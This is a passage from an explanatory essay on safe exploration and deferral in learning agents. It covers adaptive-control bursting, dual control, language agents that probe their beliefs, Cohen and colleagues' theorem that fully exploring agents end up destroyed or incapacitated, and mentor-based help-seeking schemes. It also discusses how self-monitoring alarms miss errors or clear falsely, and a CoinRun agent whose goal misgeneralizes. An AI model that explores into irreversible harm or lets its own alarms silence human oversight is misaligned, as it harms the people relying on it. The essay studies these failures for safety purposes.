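The total squared deviation is the same in every row, about as much as nine ordinary steps produce. A gentle probe therefore causes as much total squared deviation as a strong one, but it never pushes the drone far from its height at any one moment.

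Engineers call signals that vary enough to determine the model *persistently exciting*. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, gives the condition in continuous time. In steps, let *w* be the pair of signals (*y*, *u*). There must be a window length *T* and a positive number δ such that, from some time on, every window satisfies

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}\big(e\cdot w(\tau)\big)^2\;\ge\;\delta\qquad\text{for every direction } e \text{ of length one}$$

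Under the fixed rule, *w* is always (*y*, −0.7*y*), so it stays on a single line. The sum is zero in the direction (0.7, 1), which is the difference between the two pairs of *a* and *b*.

### Good control, drift and bursts

An *adaptive* controller keeps re-estimating its model and adjusts its rule to match. In the 1980s, engineers found that such controllers could work well for a long time, fail violently for a moment, and then recover, which they called *bursting*. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, credit Anderson with first showing it in 1985. Anderson suggested that a lack of persistent excitation caused it.

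España and Praly, for example, analyse a system whose output follows *y*′ = θ*y* + *u* + *d*, where *d* is a constant disturbance that the controller's model omits. The controller estimates θ and chooses *u* to bring the output to a target. Suppose θ is 1.5, the disturbance is 0.1 and the target is zero.

1. The controller starts with the correct estimate, 1.5. The disturbance holds the output at 0.1 instead of zero.
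2. The estimator has no term for a disturbance, so it attributes the leftover output to a larger θ and raises its estimate slightly at every step.
3. The stronger corrections shrink the output. After about 230 steps the estimate has reached 2.5 and the output has fallen to 0.05.
4. Above 2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, so any small fluctuation changes sign and grows.
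5. The output becomes so large that the disturbance hardly matters. A single step with an output of 10 brings the estimate back to within about 0.02 of the truth. The output settles, and the drift begins again.

During the drift, performance improves while the model gets worse. An engineer who watched only the output would have become more confident just before the failure. The failure provides the only data informative enough to correct the estimate, much as the central bank learned about low inflation only after unlucky shocks had pushed it there.

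Reducing the disturbance doesn't make the worst bursts smaller. Tsakalis proves that for a wide class of estimators, any nonzero disturbance can carry the estimate to any wrong value if the signals are weak enough. A smaller disturbance only needs a longer quiet period to do so. When the signals strengthen, the size of the error depends on how far the estimate has drifted.

In Tsakalis's simulation, a disturbance pushes the output back towards zero with a strength of 5 while the signals are small. The desired net pull is 1, so the controller learns to push outward with a strength of 4. This works until the disturbance stops, and then the outward push drives the system away from its target. A system can also change during a quiet period, and Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to such a change because it adds nothing to the error the estimator monitors.

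### When some excitation is still too little

España and Praly argue that persistent excitation, the obvious remedy of keeping the signals varied, isn't enough by itself. Their controller has only one unknown, so any constant nonzero target satisfies the formal condition. The condition requires only that δ be positive, however small, but the target's size relative to the disturbance is what matters.

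In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström analyzes the same kind of system with a target of 1, a disturbance of 0.9 and θ equal to 1.5. The output settles at exactly 1, but the estimate of θ settles at 2.4, because the error in the estimate equals the disturbance divided by the target. The loop multiplies each deviation by −0.9, so it is barely stable.

If the disturbance is larger than the target, the estimate drifts towards a value that makes the loop unstable. España and Praly expect the bursts to fade eventually if the target and the disturbance have the same sign. If their signs are opposite, the bursts can continue indefinitely, and from some starting points the estimate grows without limit.

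Another remedy is a *dead zone*, which stops the estimator from learning whenever the disturbance alone could explain the error. In Tsakalis's simulation this greatly reduced the bursts, but the controller then followed large targets less accurately. He had more success with a second estimator that tracked which parameter values the data had ruled out and stopped the first from drifting back to them. When he reordered the simulation to begin with a large target, there was no large burst, and the second estimator ended up with a much wider range of plausible values. Both remedies need a known limit on the disturbance, and neither gives the same protection in a system that changes over time.

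### Acting to steer and acting to learn

In a series of papers in 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum proposed treating every action as both a way to steer a system and a way to investigate it. He called this *dual control*. The controller includes its own beliefs in the situation it plans from:

$$V(y,\text{belief})=\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,y'^2+V(y',\text{belief}')\,\big]$$

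A probe raises the first term now and can lower the second by improving the next belief. The shop that tried the $10 price twice and the Bayesian bandit agent that sampled the unknown arm were both solving small problems of this kind.

For example, suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course and its autopilot assigns a 50% probability to the rudder being connected backwards. A turn of *u* degrees will either reduce or increase the deviation by *u*, and waves add a random error with a standard deviation of one degree. An autopilot that minimises the expected squared deviation at the next step leaves the rudder alone, because any turn raises the expected figure. It then learns nothing about the rudder and faces the same choice at the next step, so it never steers.

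A dual controller might turn by 3 degrees, which would make the deviation about 7 or about 13 degrees. The waves would make one look like the other only 0.13% of the time. With the waves included, the test raises the expected squared deviation from 101 to 110 for one step, after which the autopilot can remove nearly all of the deviation.

Full dual control is rarely practical because the controller has to plan over every belief it might later hold. Engineers usually approximate it, for instance by adding a small reward for informative actions. A dual controller also values a probe only for distinguishing between models already on its list. If the rudder is connected correctly in every model on the list, the controller assigns no value to testing the connection.

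### Test signals for masked faults

Feedback can also hide a part that is wearing out. Suppose a thermostat normally runs a heater at 30% power to hold a room at 20°C. If the heater loses half its strength, the thermostat raises the power to 60%, and the room stays at 20°C. A cold day or an open window could also have raised the setting. The fault becomes obvious only on a night when an undamaged heater would need 60% power, because the faulty one would need 120% and the room would fall below 20°C.

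A deliberate test can find the heater fault earlier. If raising the setting by 10 points for an hour warms the room by 1.0°C with a healthy heater and 0.5°C with a faulty one, the size of the rise shows whether the heater is faulty in any weather that stays steady for that hour. If the measured rise can be off by up to 0.2°C, the ranges of possible readings for the two heaters stop overlapping once the increase exceeds 8 points, so any larger test has 100% power to detect this fault.

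Campbell and Nikoukhah's book *Auxiliary Signal Design for Failure Detection* (2004) covers how to find the smallest signal that is certain to distinguish a healthy system from a faulty one. The guarantee applies only to faults the designer has modeled. For example, a test between 30% and 40% power wouldn't find a fuse that blows at 90%.

### Probing by language agents

Agents built on language models have a similar problem, because their beliefs about their surroundings can go out of date while they work. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested when such an agent should stop to check its beliefs. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, kept a list of beliefs, such as where an object was or whether a tool was available. It could probe one belief to learn the true value, but this used up a step. The tests used three simulated worlds, one about tools that depend on each other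 and two "spatial" ones about moving objects and changing routes.

They compared seven policies. The table gives the share of beliefs that were correct at the end of the spatial tasks, or a range where the paper reports two figures.

| Policy | What it probes | Correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No-Probe | Nothing | 38.7% |
| Random-Probe | A random belief | not reported |
| Periodic-Probe | Beliefs on a fixed schedule | 30.3–30.7% |
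| Self-Uncertainty | Beliefs the agent reports being unsure of | 30.3–35.2% |
| EnvProbe-Simple | Beliefs that score highest on importance, relevance to the next action, age and uncertainty | 33.9–34.1% |
| EnvProbe-Judge | The same, but a second language model can overrule the choice | 34.1% |
| Oracle-Probe | Beliefs that the researchers know to be wrong | 36.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a substantial improvement over agents that don't probe, but on these tasks the agent that never probed did best. In the world of tools, EnvProbe-Simple ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct, against 31.3% for the fixed schedule. But by the paper's count, none of EnvProbe-Simple's probes there corrected a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute that count of zero to limitations in their scoring, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from probing.

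Self-reported uncertainty was a poor guide for probing. In one comparison on the spatial tasks, probing based on it did no better than probing on a schedule. When Song and Cai removed uncertainty from EnvProbe-Simple's score in the world of tools, the share of correct beliefs rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Removing importance from the score reduced the share of correct beliefs the most, to 27.1%.

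An agent that probes only the beliefs it is unsure of can't find the errors it is confident about. If it has ten wrong beliefs and holds six of them with confidence, it will find at most four.

The parcel robot shows why more careful calculation doesn't remove this limit. If the robot thinks success rates of 90% and 20% for the bridge are equally likely, it expects to gain 0.28 nats of information from a crossing. If it is 99% sure the rate is 20%, it expects only 0.011 nats, and if it doesn't consider the 90% rate possible, it expects none. An agent can therefore see little reason to make a probe even when it has a lot to learn from it.

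### Keeping guesses apart from facts

Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, proposes a different safeguard. The agent drafts several plans and lists the facts that each one depends on. It then handles each unknown fact in one of two ways:

- If its world model is uncertain or gives a probability near 50%, the agent checks the fact in the environment and records the answer as an observation.
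- If the model is confident, the agent records the prediction as a guess and drops the plans that conflict with it.

The agent commits to a plan only if its observations, without its guesses, support everything the plan needs. A confident but wrong guess can therefore make the agent discard a good plan, but can't make it commit to a bad one. If a plan depends on six checked facts and each check has a 1% chance of error, the plan has at least a 94% chance of being feasible.

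On ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 98.7% of the time and the next-best method 98.3%, a difference of about half a task. Removing the final check raised the agent's failure rate from 2% to 9%, while removing the rule for choosing between checking and guessing raised it only to 4%. So the agent's standard for accepting evidence mattered more than how it chose its probes.

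The guarantee depends on a complete list of needed facts, which a language model writes. If the robot's plan doesn't mention the water level, the agent won't check it. Qu also points out that a check can have side effects, since looking inside a container may mean opening it.

### Confirming one guess

A good simulator can also fail to help an agent that uses it to answer the wrong question. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both images and text simulate an action before taking it. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, but average success still fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%.

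In a separate set of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator, Qian and colleagues found that models tended to settle on one answer and use the simulator to verify it. If the answer was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it, which reinforced the error. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several rival answers and choosing the one whose predictions best match the observations, but they didn't test this. The models they used, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, are no longer the strongest.

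The advice fits the formula for evidence, since a test separates two models only if they predict different results. But a simulation alone can't show which model is right, because its output comes from a model and adds no observation of the real world.

### Why exploring everything leads to ruin

All these probes work only if the agent survives them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens when some mistakes are permanent. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current position. This standard is modest because it ignores what the agent could have achieved from earlier positions. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, because nothing better is possible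 from inside the trap.

The theorem covers any event *E* and makes two assumptions:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. In the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Then, with probability 1, either *E* happens or *E* becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a fixed sequence of choices would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If *E* is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation.

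The proof uses the opposite of the doom model, a "heaven" model. Suppose the agent has tried some behaviour nine times and never tries it again. The heaven model matches the true environment until the tenth attempt and then gives the maximum reward for ever, so nothing in the agent's record contradicts it. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment must do well if the heaven model is true, so it has to make the tenth attempt. The same argument then applies to the eleventh attempt, and to every behaviour in every situation that keeps recurring.

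If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing *E*, the chance that *E* hasn't happened after *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. With ε at 1%, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%. The heaven model makes this agent test the action without end, whereas the doom model kept the pessimistic agent from ever testing it.

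A second theorem covers agents that reach the optimum only on average over time. They too end up causing *E*, unless opportunities to cause it become rare. Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random and acts on it, produces such an agent when adapted to general environments.

The result is less immediate than the paper's title suggests, because it gives no time limit. An agent that made its attempts at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the proof, but at a 1% risk per attempt it would not reach a 50% chance of ruin until step 10<sup>69</sup>. Inaccessibility can also be harmless, as when engineers fence off a cliff so that driving over it becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues reply that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of destroying itself would mean a huge loss of ability.

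The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. AIXI considers all of them too, but it isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when another test no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tested it. But an agent that stops exploring can keep a false belief forever, as Rothschild's shop did.

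### Safer ways to probe

Cohen and colleagues list several ways to explore more safely, including simulation, actions the agent can probably reverse, and help from a teacher. These methods differ in which errors they can reveal.

Simulated trials do no damage when they fail, but they test the agent's model only against the simulator. If engineers build the simulator from the same data as the model, it may contain the same mistakes. The robot whose models leave out the water level would succeed at every crossing in such a simulator. A simulator built by someone who knows the river could reveal the error.

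Reversible trials test a model in the real environment. In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) save the state of a video game, try a chosen sequence of actions, and compare the result with what the agent's model predicted. They can then return to the saved state. In one game, the model correctly predicted 72% of the changes observed in ordinary play but 61% of those that followed the chosen actions. In a harder game, the figures were 58% and 38%. The two measures may count changes differently, but the gap suggests that a record of ordinary play can make a model look more accurate than it is.

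Outside a game, an agent has to use the model it is testing to predict which actions it can undo. RECON's explorer had this problem when judging where it could recover. People can reduce the danger by changing the agent's surroundings, as parents do for a child who is exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider a broken arm acceptable in the child's case, but not a broken neck.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, who decides which risks to take. The pessimistic agent calls its mentor when it expects the mentor to earn more, while Mentee is more likely to call the more it expects to learn from watching. When the mentor isn't exploring for it, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its models. The researchers prove that Mentee, like the pessimistic agent, does at least as well as its mentor in the long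 run and calls less and less often, provided its lists include the truth.

Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee called the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

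Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only when it explores. If it generalises badly from what it has observed, it can still enter a trap by taking the action it estimates to be best.

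## When can an agent's own error detector be trusted to call for help?

Mentee would be safer if it could tell when it was generalising badly and call its mentor then. An alarm that monitors its own record might do that. But people will also draw conclusions when the alarm stays silent, and how much they can infer from that depends on the alarm's power to detect errors.

### How much silence tells us

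Suppose the parcel robot's model gives the bridge a 90% success rate, and its operators think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is only 20%, as in case A. They keep the robot on the road for its first 1,000 days, and its alarm never sounds. The chance of case A is still 10%, because the road trips would have gone the same way whatever the bridge's true success rate. Three successful bridge crossings would cut that chance to about 0.12%.

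The general rule follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of an error after silence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If the alarm is equally likely to sound whether or not the error is present, the fraction equals one and silence doesn't change the probability of the error. The same quiet record can be strong evidence against one error and no evidence against another. The table shows how likely the operators should consider each of three possible errors after 1,000 quiet road trips, if they initially gave each a 10% chance.

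| Possible error | Power of the alarm | Chance of the error after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The road succeeds 50% of the time, not 60% | over 99.99% | about 3 in a million |
| The brakes fail on one road trip in 10,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| The bridge succeeds 20% of the time, not 90% | 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 10% |

The alarm in the first row sounds if fewer than 564 trips succeed, which happens about 1% of the time when the model is right. The alarm in the second row sounds at the first brake failure, but even if the fault exists, there is a 90% chance of no brake failure in 1,000 trips. The operators would need about 24,000 trips without a brake failure to bring the chance that the fault exists down to 1%.

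An alarm also has to monitor the part of the agent that is wrong. In the agents that aimed for edge-of-reach states, that part was the value function.

### Are errors about avoided actions harmless?

Errors that the detector misses do little harm as long as they concern actions the agent avoids, such as the robot crossing the bridge. But several things can lead the robot to stop avoiding the bridge.

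Suppose the model gives the bridge a 50% chance of a successful delivery when the true chance is 20%, so the robot takes the road, which has a 60% chance. A road trip takes two hours and a bridge trip takes one. If the operators start rewarding deliveries per hour, the model predicts 0.5 deliveries an hour by bridge and 0.3 by road. The robot switches to the bridge and actually delivers 0.2 an hour. The policy has changed, while the bridge and the model have stayed the same. The drone crashed for the same reason when its operators raised the strength of its corrections.

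Circumstances can also force a new action. If the road closes and the only alternative to the bridge is a ferry with a 40% success rate, the robot chooses the bridge because it believes the bridge succeeds 50% of the time. The true rate is 20%, so the robot completes half as many deliveries as it would by ferry. It would need about 25 crossings to reach odds of 100 to 1 against its 50% estimate.

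The defence doesn't cover familiar actions with rare results. If replacing the robot costs as much as 5,000 delivered parcels are worth, a brake failure on one trip in 10,000 loses the value of half a parcel per trip on average. The robot delivers only 0.6 parcels per trip by road, so this fault cancels most of the value of its work, even though it probably wouldn't occur in 1,000 trips.

An agent could respond to these dangers by deferring either when its predictions have failed or when its next action would take it outside the region its data cover.

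### Deferring after predictions fail

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a failure trigger for a robot arm that learns what people want from the way they push it. Each of the robot's hypotheses about reward is a set of weights on features of a movement, such as the distance between the hand and the table. If a person wants the arm to stay away from their body and the robot has no feature for that, an ordinary learner will misread the push as a preference about distance from the table.

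The robot assumes that people tend to choose inputs with a low cost, including the effort of pushing:

$$P(\text{input}\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\,\times\,\text{cost under }\theta}$$

Here θ is the set of weights, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour fits it. At β = 0, the behaviour fits θ no better than random actions would. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it. If β is low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behaviour well.

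To do this in real time, the robot compares the effort of a push with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For an arm with seven joints, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{7}{2\,(\text{effort used}-\text{least effort})}$$

where effort is the sum of the squared torques. If the least effort is 1 and the person used 1.1, the estimate is 35. If the person pushed mostly sideways and used 9, it is about 0.4, which suggests that they wanted to change something else.

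*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the longer version of the work by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), proposes that when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. They first tested the confidence estimate on full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

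| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No hypothesis fits |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | In some cases, "avoid the laptop", with high confidence |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

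In the third task, some of the movements that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. A wrong hypothesis explained them well, so the robot would not have flagged an error. In the fourth task, people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so sensible demonstrations looked like noise.

In a user study on corrections, another 12 people each corrected the robot arm in four tasks, two involving a feature it had and two involving one it lacked. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its final movement significantly closer to the desired one than the standard method did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with β estimation (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task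 did not differ significantly.

In that study, the robot learned less from a push when it couldn't explain the push well. It didn't ask a question or hand over control, so the study is stronger evidence for the detector than for using it to call for help. The significance tests also compare averages, so they don't show how often the detector would catch an individual misunderstood push.

Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a rich set of hypotheses will nearly always contain one that explains a given input. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of accounting for a push by coincidence, independently of the others. The robot would then miss 14% of the pushes it should flag if it had three features, and 92% if it had 50. More varied input helps, because one wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain all of it. The method also can't distinguish a missing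 feature from a wrong assumption about how people push.

Richer models usually predict better, so this weakness could grow as agents improve. Even a powerful failure trigger fires only after a failure, which is too late if the first failure destroys the robot.

### Asking before leaving familiar ground

A coverage trigger can call for help without a failure. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks its mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never learns these chances, only the mentor's answers. Its goal is to be nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole run.

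Their central assumption is *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's choice there. For any other situation *x*′,

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

So what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do now, and the possible difference grows with the distance between the two. The agent works as follows:

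1. It picks a policy that has agreed well with the mentor's past answers and looks up the action that this policy recommends.
2. It finds the nearest situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to keep checking its policies against the mentor.

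Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance limit restricts how much risk each one adds. Suppose only the water level matters, *L* is 0.1 per metre and the limit is one centimetre. A mistaken action then adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, and 20 mistakes add at most 2 points.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both shrink to zero as the planned run gets longer. They assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn.

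They prove that, without that restriction on the mentor, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. For example, there might be 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right action that gives no clue about the others. If *L* is 1 and situations lie between 0 and 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000. But an agent that guesses through a million steps gets half of them wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

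The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds reward. It compares the agent's whole run with the mentor's run from the same start, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided gets no credit for doing its best inside it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

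The bounds are weak when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps allows the agent to ask for help on about 3% of steps if each situation is described by one number, 53% if by ten, and 93% if by a hundred. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

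*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines the safe region by what the mentor, called the "advisor" in the paper, might do. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with a policy for the mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can earn, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

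As in Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random and plans the best action under it. If the advisor would never take that action in that state under any one of the remaining hypotheses, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise the action is safe under every remaining hypothesis, since the advisor never enters traps. An advisor who crosses a good bridge on one trip in 20 can therefore teach the agent to cross every time, whereas Plaut's agents are only guaranteed to do about as well as their mentor.

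If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations increases only tenfold, and the bound on lost reward per step falls to a tenth of its previous value. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, so it could drop the true one by bad luck. If ten hypotheses start out equally likely and the cut-off is 0.1%, the chance of dropping the true one is at most 1%.

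Both approaches differ from Cohen and Hutter's agent, which calls for help when it expects the mentor to earn more reward than it would. The next table shows the simplest version of each trigger applied to the parcel robot.

| Error | Defer after failed predictions | Defer before unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model overrates a bridge the robot has never crossed | After about four crossings | Before the first crossing |
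| The model underrates the bridge | Never | Never, because the robot doesn't plan to cross |
| The brakes fail on one road trip in 10,000 | After the first failure | Never, because the road is familiar |
| The robot's description of a day leaves out the water level | After enough crossings fail | Never, once crossing is familiar |

Using both triggers would cover more errors than either alone, but neither detects the underrated bridge. Kosoy's agent could detect it if a more optimistic hypothesis is on its list, because the agent sometimes plans as if such a hypothesis were true.

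### Tests with neural networks

A coverage trigger depends on how the agent represents its situation, and a trained network may leave out a feature that matters. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

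Trinh and colleagues first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next move. This helped, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. They then used Deep SVDD, which learns what normal inputs look like and scores how unusual a new one is. Deep SVDD worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as the best of these methods, and significantly better than the one that asked when unsure.

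To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels. The first used the image and called for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second used only the agent's internal representation and called for help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that relies on that network can't recognize a misplaced coin as new, just as a robot that doesn't record the water level can't recognize high water as new.

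Random asking does well partly because it doesn't depend on what the agent notices. If a danger lasts ten steps and the agent asks at random on 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance of asking at least once during that time, whether or not it detects the danger. However, it also asks many unnecessary questions.

The result extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the stronger methods. Triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. In 10 environments, a trigger trained with access to the test conditions did much better than any trained without that access, so existing methods could improve a lot. The experts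 in this benchmark were programs, and the penalty for asking one was always the same.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent built on a language model should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the mentor's expected loss plus any loss from asking, so uncertainty alone is the wrong trigger. If the agent would be wrong 30% of the time and the mentor 35%, asking is pointless, however unsure the agent is. Deferring is most useful before the agent commits itself, because side effects can build up afterwards, which favours triggers that act early. But a confidently wrong agent will underestimate its own loss and won't ask.

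The mentor's error rate can also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work on deferral assumes the mentor's reliability is constant, although people get tired and have biases. Their method uses the mentor's recent performance to decide whether to defer. In tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods.

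False alarms could make the tiredness worse. Suppose a fault is present on one day in 1,000, and a daily check catches 95% of faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of fault-free days. About ten in every eleven calls will then be false alarms, and a mentor who gets used to them may pay less attention to a real call.

### How calling for help changes the evidence

Once an alarm puts a mentor in control, the mentor's actions determine what data the agent sees. Suppose the river is high on 30% of days, and crossings succeed 90% of the time at low water but only 20% at high water. The robot's model leaves out the water level and predicts 90% every day. The robot crosses daily and succeeds 69% of the time, so each crossing adds an average of about 0.17 nats of evidence for a 69% success rate over the predicted 90%. After about a month, the odds against the model reach 100 to 1 and the alarm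 sounds.

The mentor takes over, crosses at low water and takes the road at high water. Deliveries rise to 81%. The crossings now succeed 90% of the time, as the robot's model predicts. If the robot adds these crossings to its record, each one adds an average of 0.13 nats of evidence for the false figure. After seven or eight weeks, about 37 crossings have cancelled all the evidence that set off the alarm.

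The robot's model hasn't changed. The 90% figure is right for the crossings the mentor chooses but wrong for those the robot would choose. If the robot regains control when the alarm clears, it will cross at high water again. A cruder alarm that counts errors over the last 20 trips would clear even sooner, and would clear even if the mentor never used the bridge, much as Lanzani's robot lost its caution during road trips.

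A poor expert can also distort the data an agent learns from. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods in which an agent consults an existing controller, the expert, while it learns, and found that no method was best in every setting. Some methods hand control to the expert during training and start the agent off with the expert's data. When the expert was badly tuned, that data impaired the agent's later learning, and the performance of those methods collapsed.

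### When to clear the alarm

The agents of Plaut and Kosoy decide at every step whether to ask, so their theorems don't cover when to reset an alarm. Danesh and colleagues' agents decide when to take back control, but they do this to save the expert's time, and their policies stay the same. The rules below are inferred from how evidence adds up and would need testing.

The alarm should stay on until someone has changed the model or restricted the policy so that it no longer relies on the faulty part. Time alone shouldn't clear it, nor should a run of good predictions under the mentor. The record should also show who chose each action, so that the mentor's successes aren't counted as the robot's.

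While the mentor is in charge, the robot can record each day what it would have done. In the river example, it would have crossed on the 30% of days when the mentor took the road. This disagreement continues after the success rate has recovered, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the mentor is avoiding situations where the model fails. The mentor might instead be taking the road out of habit.

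A repaired model should explain the failures that set off the alarm, but fitting those failures isn't enough. The best test is to repeat the conditions of the failure under supervision. If the old fault is still there, collecting the 4.2 nats of evidence needed for 95% power and a 1% false-alarm rate takes about three crossings at high water, compared with about 25 on days picked at random. If a crossing at high water could destroy the robot, engineers shouldn't run this test, and it is safer to bar the robot from the bridge when the water is high.

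Repeating a test until the robot passes also weakens the test. If a faulty robot has a 5% chance of passing each weekly check, and the engineers clear the alarm at the first pass, the robot has a 64% chance of being back in charge within 20 weeks.
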